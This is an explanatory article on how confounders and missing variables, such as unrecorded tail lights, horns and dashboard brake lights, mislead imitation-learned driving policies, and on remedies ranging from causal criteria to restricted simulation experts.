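# Confounding variables in self-driving models: missing training factors and behaviour in crashes

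## How driving models learn, and what a confounder does to them

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car, and much of that software now consists of neural networks trained on recorded driving. A recording contains what the car's sensors registered and what the driver did next, but not the driver's reasons. A network that learns to reproduce the driver's actions can therefore come to depend on something that tends to accompany those actions without causing them, and nobody may notice until the car meets a situation where the two no longer occur together. Statisticians call a variable that creates this kind of misleading association a confounder. Confounders can also distort the crash statistics that companies, regulators and researchers use to judge whether automated cars are safer than human drivers.

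### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of separate parts that made up most driving software for more than two decades. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. A perception module finds the lanes, cars and pedestrians in the data and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. A planner works out the car's own path, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers tuned each part by hand and wrote rules for unusual situations, which are effectively unlimited in number.

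At the leading companies, learned networks have since taken over most of this chain. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), by Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy, describes a single network that turns video and other sensor data into the next steering and acceleration command. Waymo's driverless taxis use a system with more visible structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, another interprets rare scenes with the help of a model trained on images and text, and a third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer also uses AI, but it tests the path against physical limits and traffic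 law.

Engineers call both designs "end-to-end", which confuses people. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a Waymo researcher explains that the phrase describes how a system learns, with error signals flowing back through all its parts, and not how many parts it has. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also count systems with plenty of internal structure as end-to-end. For confounding, the number of parts matters less than how the relevant variables are chosen. In the old chain, a programmer listed the variables that could slow the car down, but a learned planner picks them up from its training data, so engineers have to find out afterwards which ones it uses.

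### Learning by imitation

A driving policy is the function that turns what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of drivers. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s that mapped images of the road to steering commands.

The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Engineers cut the recordings into moments and pair each observation s (camera images, speed, planned route) with the action a that the driver took. The network receives s and outputs an action, a loss function ℓ measures how far that output lies from a, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small:

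learned policy = the π that minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over the recorded pairs (s, a)

This expression does not include the driver's reasons for acting. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) pointed out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the procedure ignores cause and effect, so any input that helps to predict the action will lower the loss. Elluswamy estimated that thirty seconds of Tesla's sensor data contains about two billion tokens, the small units into which a network's input is divided, while the output is roughly two tokens. He warned against spurious correlations between input and output. By his account, Tesla's approach is to select training data that cover the whole range of driving, including rare events.

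Imitation has a second weakness, distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. A new city or a first snowfall can cause it, and so can the policy's own errors. Human drivers make small corrections that keep the car near the middle of its lane, so the training data contain few examples of a car that has drifted to the edge. A policy that drifts a little therefore reaches a position it has rarely encountered in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

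*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how fast a policy's mistakes can accumulate. If a policy errs once in a thousand moments and its mistakes stay isolated, the expected number over a drive of 100 moments is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. If each mistake leads to others, the worst-case bound grows with the square of the drive's length, giving 100² × 0.001, or 10. A test that only compares the policy's output with recorded driving cannot show this growth, because the policy's mistakes don't change what happens next in the recording.

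Developers therefore rarely rely on imitation alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage method in which imitation is followed by reinforcement learning, largely in simulation, that rewards safe and smooth driving rather than similarity to a human driver. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) drops human trajectories altogether. It turns driving logs into interactive simulations, trains a teacher policy in them by trial and error, and then trains a camera-only planner to follow the teacher. On nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human drivers' paths. Rewards reduce the incentive to copy a driver's habits, but these simulations are still built from logs, so a variable missing from the logs will probably be missing from the simulation too.

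Outsiders can rarely check which variables those are. Nvidia, for example, published the weights of its Alpamayo 1 driving model but not the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026).

### Seeing a cue and setting it

Three variables are enough to show what a confounder does. Let X be a cue in the policy's input, A the driver's action, and Z something that influences both. An arrow means "influences":

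X ← Z → A

The graph may also have an arrow from X to A, if the driver responds to the cue. Even without that arrow, X and A will tend to occur together because Z affects both. Statisticians call the route from X to A through Z a backdoor path, since it starts with an arrow pointing into X. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw this graph for a driving planner. Their Z is the context of the scene, including the weather, the road layout, the traffic density and any quirks in how the data were assembled. This context affects both what the perception system outputs and what the driver does.

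The older textbook definition counted any variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome as a confounder. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, show that this is too loose, because adjusting for some of these variables creates bias. They propose that a confounder is a member of a minimal set of prior variables, where adjusting for the whole set removes the bias but adjusting for only part of it does not.

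An intervention, written do(X), means setting the variable X by hand to see what changes as a result. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine. The pressure gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

In the same way, P(A | X) is the probability of the action among moments in which the cue happened to be present, and P(A | do(X)) is its probability if somebody made the cue present regardless of circumstances. Both are averages over the possible values z of the confounder:

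P(A | X) = Σ_z P(A | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X)

P(A | do(X)) = Σ_z P(A | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The second line is the backdoor adjustment formula, which differs from the first line only in its last factor. The first line is the observational quantity that behaviour cloning fits, and it weights each value of Z by how common that value is when the cue is present. The adjustment formula weights each value by how common it is overall, which cuts the link from Z to X.

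### An invented example: wipers and rain

The following numbers are made up. It rains 20% of the time. Wipers are on in 90% of rainy moments and 5% of dry ones. Drivers go slowly in 80% of rainy moments and 10% of dry ones, and for a given weather the wipers make no difference to their speed. Out of 1,000 recorded moments:

| | Wipers on | Of these, slow | Wipers off | Of these, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
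| Rain (200) | 180 | 144 | 20 | 16 |
| Dry (800) | 40 | 4 | 760 | 76 |
| Total (1,000) | 220 | 148 | 780 | 92 |

Drivers go slowly in 148 of 220 moments (67%) with the wipers on and 92 of 780 (12%) with them off, so the wipers appear to influence speed strongly.

Now suppose somebody switches the wipers on in all 1,000 moments. The weather and the drivers' reactions to it stay the same. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, so drivers go slowly 24% of the time. The result would be the same with every wiper switched off, so the wipers have no effect on speed.

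A model whose input includes the wipers but not the rain would learn that drivers go slowly 67% of the time when the wipers are on and 12% of the time when they are off. If it always picks the likelier action, it goes slowly whenever the wipers are on. That rule agrees with the recorded drivers in 836 of the 1,000 moments, compared with 760 for a rule of never slowing down, so the wipers look like a useful input when the model is tested against recorded driving. They are useful as long as wipers go on for the usual reason, because they are then the best guide to rain that this model has. Kaddour and colleagues argue that, in general, ignoring such an association would be wasteful.

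The model makes mistakes when something other than rain determines whether the wipers are on. If the wipers are clearing dust off the windscreen on a dry day, the car slows down unnecessarily. If the wiper motor is broken in a downpour, the car keeps to its dry-weather speed, although 80% of drivers would have slowed down. More recordings of the same kind would not correct these mistakes, only make the 67% estimate more precise.

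Training the model towards the 24% would not help either, because a policy that gave the same answer whatever the wipers were doing would avoid the spurious cue but never react to rain. Recording the rain would help. With rain in the input, the wipers add no information, and the rule "slow down in rain" matches the drivers in 880 moments out of 1,000. The adjustment formula also requires data on the rain, as well as knowledge of which variable influences which. Methods that build the formula into imitation learning, such as the one in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), assume that someone supplies the causal graph, which seems difficult when the input is raw video.

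### Four problems under one name

"Confounding" is a loose name for at least four different problems, which need different remedies.

In the wiper example, the recordings lack a cause of the driver's behaviour. Real equivalents include a horn in video without sound, or a tail light that drone footage does not show. The missing cause is a confounder in the strict sense if it also influences something the model does receive. If a horn makes pedestrians turn their heads as well as making the driver brake, a model without sound may learn to brake for turned heads. A missing cause that does not affect the input produces a different fault. Early imitation policies received neither the driver's destination nor any cue to it, so at a junction the same image could be paired with a left turn, a right turn or neither. A model trained to minimise its average error tends to average these options, and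 KE:SAI describe the result as a path that runs between the lanes. Guan and colleagues report that researchers dealt with the ambiguity by adding the missing variable, a command such as "turn left", to the input.

A policy can also rely on a cue that is not a cause even when the real reason is in the data. This is usually called causal confusion, and the standard example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Researchers disagree about whether it counts as confounding. De Haan and colleagues say it does, because the previous situation and the previous action influence both what the car senses now and what the driver does now. By the strict test, X and A are unconfounded exactly when P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X), and Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in the experiments they examined, where every variable was recorded. They attribute these failures to finite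 data or a model that cannot represent the driver's behaviour, with distribution shift then magnifying the error. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder that influences both the braking and the cue.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the camera recorded the hazard. Spencer and colleagues have the stronger argument if it did, and more varied data or a different training method can in principle fix the policy. If the hazard is out of view, the confounding is real and more of the same data will not remove it. The practical problem remains whether or not it is called confounding. KE:SAI still had to design their 2026 training recipe around it, because policies given points along the intended route will steer towards a point even when it lies off the road.

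Situations missing from the data are a separate problem from confounding. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that rare events are sparse or missing in recordings of ordinary driving, and crashes are the obvious example. If a situation X never occurs, the recordings provide no estimate of P(A | X), not even a biased one. The network will still produce an output, but only by extrapolating from other situations. The backdoor formula does not solve this, because it needs P(A | X, Z = z) for every value of z, including combinations that nobody has recorded. Somebody has to stage or simulate the missing situation, or write a rule for it.

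Confounding in its original, strict sense can also bias comparisons of crash rates, but this affects the assessment of the car's safety, not the driving policy. Here X is whether software or a human drives, and the outcome is a crash. Road type, weather and time of day can influence both, because companies choose where and when their cars operate. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver over the same distance, depending on the severity of the crash, for more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. The human figure comes from the cities where Waymo operates, which accounts for differences between cities but does not by itself account for differences between streets and hours within them. Differences in reporting can also bias such comparisons, but they are not confounding. If one side reports every scraped bumper and the other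 includes only crashes reported to the police, adjusting for roads and hours will not correct the error.

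## The tail light that drone footage does not show

Drone footage of motorway traffic records each car's position and speed, but not its lights. The drivers in the footage could see the lights and acted on them, so a policy trained on it lacks some of the information behind their decisions. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) gives the example of a car about to change lanes. The driver behind sees its indicator and adjusts speed, and then the car moves over. Without the indicator in the data, the change of speed seems to cause the lane change. *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) reports that neither highD nor NGSIM, two collections of highway recordings that researchers use, properly records vehicle lights.

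### A model small enough to work out by hand

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) reduced the scene to variables that are either 0 or 1. S is the recorded speeds and positions, L is the tail light of the car ahead, A is the driver's acceleration, and Y is the outcome, where 1 is good. U is a hidden coin toss that makes the light unpredictable. ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two sides is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1.

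S and U are independent fair coin tosses

L = S ⊕ U

A = S ⊕ ¬L

Y = A ⊕ S ⊕ L

This gives four equally likely situations:

| S (recorded) | L (not recorded) | Driver's action A | Outcome if A = 0 | Outcome if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The driver picks the right action in every row, so the expected reward is 1. The drone does not record the second column. In the remaining data, the driver chooses 0 and 1 equally often for each value of S. Behaviour cloning fits P(A | S), which is 0.5 everywhere, so the clone chooses at random. Nobody could tell the clone from the driver using a table of S and A, but the clone's choices are unrelated to the light, so its expected reward is 0.5.

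No other rule based on S does better. For instance, "always choose 1 when S is 0" is right in the first row and wrong in the second. As with the wipers, more footage wouldn't help.

Inverse reinforcement learning fails in a similar way to copying the driver's actions. It infers a reward that would explain the driver's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a drone example in which the footage does not capture a car horn or the wind. The driver again earns a reward of 1, while the policy from standard inverse reinforcement learning earns 0.5.

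These examples are designed as worst cases. In the binary model, speeds and positions carry no information about the light, but a real car slows down when it brakes, and a drone can measure that a moment later. The loss on a real motorway would presumably be smaller and occur mostly in the short interval when the light is on but the speed has hardly changed.

### When copying still works

A missing variable doesn't always ruin imitation. Suppose a loose wire makes the tail light flicker at random, and the driver lifts off the accelerator whenever it flickers. The light now influences the action but not the outcome. A clone that lifts off equally often, at moments unrelated to the flickers, will do exactly as well as the driver.

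Two sums show the difference. The first gives the driver's outcomes and the second the clone's:

P(y) = Σ P(y | s, l, a) · P(a | s, l) · P(s, l)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | s, l, a) · P(a | s) · P(s, l)

Both lines sum over all values of s, l and a, and they differ only in the middle factor, because the clone chooses its action without l. If the light does not affect the outcome, the first factor becomes P(y | s, a), and summing over l makes the two lines equal.

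Zhang and colleagues generalised this into a test on the causal graph, which they call the π-backdoor criterion (π is the usual symbol for a policy). In words, the policy needs a set of inputs that accounts for every connection between the action and the outcome except the effect of the action itself. Formally, let G be the graph and W a set of variables that the policy is allowed to use. W passes if

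Y is independent of A given W, in the graph G after deleting every arrow that leaves A.

With those arrows gone, only backdoor paths can still connect A and Y. In the tail-light graph, the path A ← L → Y remains open because no recorded variable lies on it, so the test fails. Without the arrow from L to Y, the set {S} passes, and the right policy is P(a | s), the same policy that ordinary cloning learns.

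The criterion is necessary and sufficient for the policy to match the driver in every possible world that fits the graph. A failed test therefore means that the graph alone cannot guarantee success, though the clone may still do well on a particular road. Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm for some of the failed cases. It uses the probabilities in the data as well as the graph, and it needs a recorded stand-in for the outcome, a variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. It cannot help with the binary tail-light model, where every policy restricted to S earns 0.5.

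An extra input can make a policy worse at imitating the driver. Zhang and colleagues modified the highD data so that the policy could also see whether a car on the left was braking. In their graph, that car brakes because of the tail light or the weather. The weather also affects the outcome, but the driver being copied reacts to the light and not to the weather. A policy that uses the left car's braking therefore ends up reacting indirectly to the weather. When the policy saw only the speed of the car ahead, its distribution of outcomes differed from the driver's by 0.0018. Adding the left car's braking raised the difference to 0.2937. The outcome was an invented variable, so the test confirms the theory on realistic trajectories but does not show that any policy drove better.

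### The horn, the side cameras and sequences of actions

The missing information may also be available in another form. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a driver who reacts to a horn and a learner that has video without sound. Three coin tosses, each 0 or 1, represent the traffic in front, behind and to the side. The horn sounds when an odd number of them come up 1, and the driver does what the horn indicates, which is always right. A learner with cameras on all sides can compute from the traffic whether the horn would be sounding, and so match the driver. If the car has no side cameras, every policy earns 0.5 again.

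So a microphone is unnecessary in this model, but only because the visible traffic completely determines when the horn sounds. In real traffic, when a horn sounds also depends on another driver's judgement.

Driving is also a sequence of actions, and applying a standard backdoor test to each one is not enough. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two actions that passes the standard test for sequences, yet the imitator scores only 0.5. The demonstrator's first action depended on a hidden variable, and the second worked out well only in combination with the first. Their version of the criterion starts with the last action and moves backwards, checking each action on the assumption that the imitator, not the demonstrator, will perform all the later ones. It also allows an action to fail the check if later actions cancel its effect on the outcome, because the imitator then doesn't need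 to copy it properly.

Checking a whole drive this way becomes impractical. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* checks only a sliding window of recent moments, assuming that influences fade with time. Its main test uses a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a hidden wind disturbs both the robot and its compass. Methods that used every input, including the compass, almost never reached the goal. Behaviour cloning restricted to the right inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one. With a humanoid robot and still longer runs, it reached only 30.8% because small errors accumulated. The paper's new algorithms averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, though none of these tasks involved driving.

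### Who draws the graph

All of these results depend on an assumed causal graph, and reasonable people can draw different graphs of the same road scene. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, the tail light has an arrow to the outcome, and imitation is impossible. Ruan and Di also leave the light unrecorded, but imitation is possible in their template for human driving, where the outcome depends on the recorded state, the action and a hidden factor such as a slippery road, and the light has no arrow to it.

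Whether the graph needs an arrow from the tail light to the outcome depends on what the recorded state contains. The light matters only because it signals that the car ahead is slowing, so if the data already include that car's deceleration, leaving the arrow out seems defensible. If they include only positions and speeds, the light provides information about the next second that no recorded variable does, and the arrow should be included. The data cannot settle the question, because they record neither the light nor the outcome.

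Ruan and Di's template leads them to recommend giving the policy the current state, the previous state and the previous action. They tested this with adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In a synthetic car-following task, where the demonstrator's reward is 1, this policy scored 0.892. The same method with only the current state scored 0.196, and behaviour cloning scored 0.281. Adding a third time step lowered the score to 0.592, and a network with an open-ended memory scored 0.238.

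They also used real NGSIM trajectories from US Highway 101, replayed in a simulator around the learned car. The two-step policy's accelerations were the closest to those of human drivers, with a divergence of 0.061 compared with 0.677 for behaviour cloning (0 is a perfect match). This is better evidence than a toy task, but it does not show that the template is correct, since a second time step can help for other reasons, such as letting the policy estimate how the car ahead is decelerating. Following the recommendation also risks a standard form of causal confusion, in which a policy that receives its own previous action simply learns to repeat it.

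Since raw video is hard to turn into a graph, the criterion seems most useful earlier, when engineers decide what to record. They can list what a driver perceives, mark what the sensors miss, and check whether each missing item affects the outcome and whether a recorded variable reveals it. Ruan and Di similarly conclude that their theory gives a causal reason for putting more sensors on the recording car.

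### Using the past in place of the missing variable

Other methods need less knowledge of the graph but make assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves over time. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of hidden variable. The expert knows about one kind and acts on it, as with the tail light. The other is noise that the expert doesn't know about either, such as a gust of wind that disturbs both the car's position and its steering. They write the recorded action at time t as

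a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

where π_E is the expert's policy, s_t the recorded state, u_t what only the expert knows and ε_t the noise.

The noise is a problem because it leaves traces in the state. If a gust has been pushing the car to the left, the recent positions partly reveal the gust, and a clone will treat its effect on the steering as something the driver intended. An instrumental variable, a tool from econometrics, gets around this. It is a variable that is related to the input, unrelated to the noise, and without any influence on the action except through the input. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the recording, up to k steps ago. If gusts last less than k steps, the car's position back then says nothing about the present gust, but it still helps to predict where the car is now. They look for a policy π_h, based on the history h_t, whose errors average out to zero given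 that older history:

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

The instrument removes only the noise. The policy still has to use the history to infer what the expert knew, and the best it can learn is the expert's average action given that history. If the history contains no clue to the tail light, that average again amounts to a coin toss.

The method also assumes that the noise is simply added to the action and that the user knows k or an upper limit for it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot confirm the value of k. The method did better than the alternatives on an invented airline-pricing problem and three simulated walking or running robots. In the pricing problem, most of its advantage over an earlier instrumental-variable method had disappeared once k reached 20 steps, because a history that old gives little information about the present.

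*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses the choice of k. Its motivating example is a driver whose phone distracts them for an unknown time, affecting both speed and steering. The method takes past states one at a time, fits a policy with each as the instrument, and checks whether the leftover errors are independent of that state. If they are not, the state is too recent and the method tries an older one. It picked a valid state more than 80% of the time across the noise distributions in the experiments. However, in a linear system with bell-curve noise throughout, every candidate passes the check, including invalid ones. The experiments used a simulated moon lander and two simulated robots, and no driving data.

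A third approach is to infer the hidden variable while acting. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A policy without the forecast could infer from the car's response whether the road is icy. But the drivers in the recordings who knew of ice drove slowly, so the policy may learn to treat speed as evidence about ice. It may then infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

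Their simplest test makes the error easy to calculate. One of five levers is good, and pays out with probability 3/4 while the others pay out with probability 1/4. The expert knows the good lever and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator pulls a lever at random and gets nothing. If it treats its own pull as though the expert had chosen it, the probability that this lever is the good one becomes

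(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

This is up from 1/5, so a failure has made the imitator more confident. Using do(action) requires leaving out the factors for the choice of lever, which gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or 1/13.

Vuorio and colleagues avoid the error by training the inference on data the imitator collects itself, because the imitator's actions cannot contain the expert's knowledge. In the lever problem and three simulated control tasks, the method clearly beat ordinary cloning. In two of the control tasks it matched DAgger, an older method that keeps asking the expert what to do in situations the learner reaches. But it assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed for a whole episode, whereas a tail light changes within seconds. Vuorio and colleagues note that this assumption may not suit driving, where conditions can change from one stretch of road to the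 next. The imitator must also be free to explore, which is not an option on real ice.

### A simulated expert that sees too much

In a driving simulator the same mismatch arises by design. Researchers rarely have humans drive in simulation, because it is expensive. Instead, they use a driving program with access to the exact state of the simulated world, and train a student model to copy it using only cameras and other sensors. This is called "learning by cheating". Guan and colleagues attribute its influence to the student still driving from sensor data alone, as it would have to on a road. The practice is still standard in CARLA, an open-source simulator. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) lists two popular sources of CARLA training data, and both come from programs with this privileged access.

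*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examined how a student model is harmed by learning from an expert that has information the student lacks. The study started from PDM-Lite, an expert made of hand-written rules. PDM-Lite brakes for pedestrians the student's cameras cannot see. It also knows the exact speed and acceleration of every other car, so it can pass through gaps that would be reckless for a driver who had to estimate those values. It follows a detailed route, while the student receives only a single target point ahead.

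The remedy was to restrict the expert. The new version ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. Since the student is not told the speed limit, the expert drives no faster than the surrounding traffic, even where the limit is higher. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby without relying on a precise forecast of their paths, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic.

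Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations, with a maximum of 100.

| Student trained on | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
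| Restricted expert, target point fed in earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| The same, with three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The rise from 22.5 to 34.1 is the clearest evidence in this area that an expert's hidden knowledge harms the policy that copies it, because only the demonstrations changed. The restricted expert drove about as well as the original, and both scored 73 on the long routes. In the last two rows, the network and its inputs changed instead, which weakened the student's tendency to steer straight for a target point, even through traffic. The student also left its route more often after these changes, because it had been steering toward the target point to find its way back.

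With more data, a larger network and added radar, the final student scored 62 on the long routes and 95 on the short ones. The gap to the expert remains clearest in the share of short routes completed without any violation, which was 86.8% for the student and 96.6% for the expert. In a town withheld from training, the student scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted driving score, while the original expert scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the accumulation of errors in behaviour cloning.

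In the tail-light graph, restricting the expert deletes the arrow from L to A, which removes the backdoor path and lets the student copy what it is shown. The restriction adds no information, so in the binary model a driver who could not see the light would earn 0.5, as would a perfect copy of that driver. The restricted expert avoided such a loss because its rules replaced precise knowledge with caution, which a student can learn from camera images.

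The simulator is also the one setting where the graph is easy to supply, at least the expert's side of it, because engineers can read in the code what a rule-based expert reacts to and remove it. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. Developers who train on human driving can't remove a horn from what the driver heard, so they would have to record the sound or find another sensor that reveals the same information.

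## Policies that copy the driver's last action

Giving a policy more of what the driver perceived helps when a real cause is missing, but inputs that result from what the driver has just done can make it worse. The standard example comes from de Haan and colleagues. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same video, one with the dashboard visible and the other with it covered. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly because the light is on during all of the braking except the very start. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car keeps going towards a pedestrian. The second network can't see the light, so it learns to respond to the pedestrian and drives well.

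The two networks are an illustration. The evidence for the argument comes from experiments with games and simulated robots, and from one set of driving results from another group.

### Why the light predicts braking

The light doesn't influence the driver, so the association between the two must have another source. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the source is the previous moment, meaning the previous situation together with the driver's previous action:

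brake light now ← previous moment → pedestrian in view now → driver brakes now

While a competent driver decides when to brake, a lit brake light usually means there is still a reason to brake. If the driver braked for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, the pedestrian is usually still there. Once the policy is driving, the previous action is its own, so the light only shows that the policy braked, for good or bad reasons. Handing control to the policy is therefore enough to cause a distribution shift, even on the same road in the same weather.

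De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a toy problem in which a car must rock its way out of a valley), a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained two versions of the same network on the same demonstrations. One received the previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen, while the other received random noise in its place or the unaltered image. Both versions predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. Without the previous action, scores approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew, but policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had a lower prediction error but also a lower game score.

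The driving results come from Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies on overhead views in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's own recent path and the other did not. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the comparison:

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
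| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted recorded driving better drove about half as far as the other. The collision counts varied a lot (plus or minus 5.72 with the past path and 2.55 without), so the difference in distance is more reliable. De Haan and colleagues attribute these results to causal confusion, which the original experiment did not test for.

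### Searching for the inputs that matter

Their remedy has two stages. Suppose the policy has n inputs, and let G be a mask, a string of n zeros and ones that says which inputs the policy may use. The network computes

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies the two strings element by element, so a zero in the mask blanks out that input. The network also receives the mask itself, so that it can tell a blanked input from a real reading of zero. During training, each example gets a random mask. The result is a single network that contains a policy for every possible mask.

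The second stage chooses a mask. The recordings can't do this, because a mask that lets the brake light through scores as well on them as the right one, or better. The policy has to act:

1. Give every input a weight of zero.
2. Draw a mask at random, favouring inputs with higher weights.
3. Drive one episode with that mask and note the total reward.
4. Refit the weights by linear regression on all episodes so far, and go back to step 2.

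At the end, the algorithm keeps the inputs with positive weights. An expert can also replace the reward. The policies drive for a while, the algorithm picks the situations where policies with different masks would act most differently, and the expert says what they would have done there. The algorithm then chooses the mask whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of episodes were enough to close most of the gap to the policy that never received the previous action. Adversarial imitation needed about 1,500 episodes to do the same on Hopper. Expert queries worked on these two tasks but not on the Atari games.

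For n inputs there are 2^n possible masks, which means 8 for three inputs, about a billion for the 30 used in Pong, and about 10^15 for the 50 used in another of the games. The regression avoids trying them all by fitting only one weight per input. This assumes that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward whatever the other inputs are, which seems doubtful for driving. The car's speed, for instance, is most useful in combination with the speed limit.

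The method also needs inputs that are separate, meaningful quantities, which pixels are not. So for the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed the three inputs of MountainCar, the score fell from −137 to −145 with interventions by driving, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) later tested the method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They could not run it on the two simulated robots with the most inputs, and it scored below ordinary cloning on the other four.

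Testing a mask means driving with it, and some masks ignore pedestrians, so testing them for a real car requires a good simulator. A mask also either keeps an input or removes it entirely, whereas a car's speed and recent path are both useful and misleading.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a simpler remedy, used in a planner at Waymo. The planner received a drawing of the scene from above, including a trail of dots for the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The paper warns that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows that the car is already slowing down. A network that learned this would never stop when driving by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore deleted the whole trail except for the current position in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other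 information to predict what the driver did next.

They then checked the final model in 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly in all of them, so it was responding to the sign and not just to its own deceleration. It is unclear how much deleting the trail contributed, because every model they compared had that treatment, and the final one had also trained on simulated collisions. They had also removed long stationary stretches from the training data, which may have helped them avoid the next problem.

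In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that some cars in the CARLA simulator stopped and never moved off again, which they called the inertia problem. Their policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds (an invented figure) and the recording has ten frames per second. The driver stays put in 299 of those 300 frames, so the rule "if the speed is zero, stay" is right 99.7% of the time. Recording more hours of similar driving doesn't change that ratio.

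More data could even make the driving worse. These are their results in a town and weather that the policy had not met in training:

| Outcome (% of episodes) | Trained on 10 hours | Trained on 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Empty town: reached the goal | 90.7 | 55.3 |
| Empty town: hit something | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Empty town: ran out of time | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Regular traffic: reached the goal | 56.7 | 42.7 |
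| Regular traffic: ran out of time | 6.0 | 28.0 |

In the empty town, the policy with more training data hit fewer things but failed far more often, because it ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues found that the share of episodes in which the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out also rose with the amount of training data.

In familiar weather, however, timeouts in the same empty new town fell from 12.7% to 7.7% with the larger dataset. Part of the jump from 4% to 42% may also be due to chance, because two policies trained on identical data with different random seeds behaved quite differently. One tended to hit other cars, and the other tended to stop for no reason.

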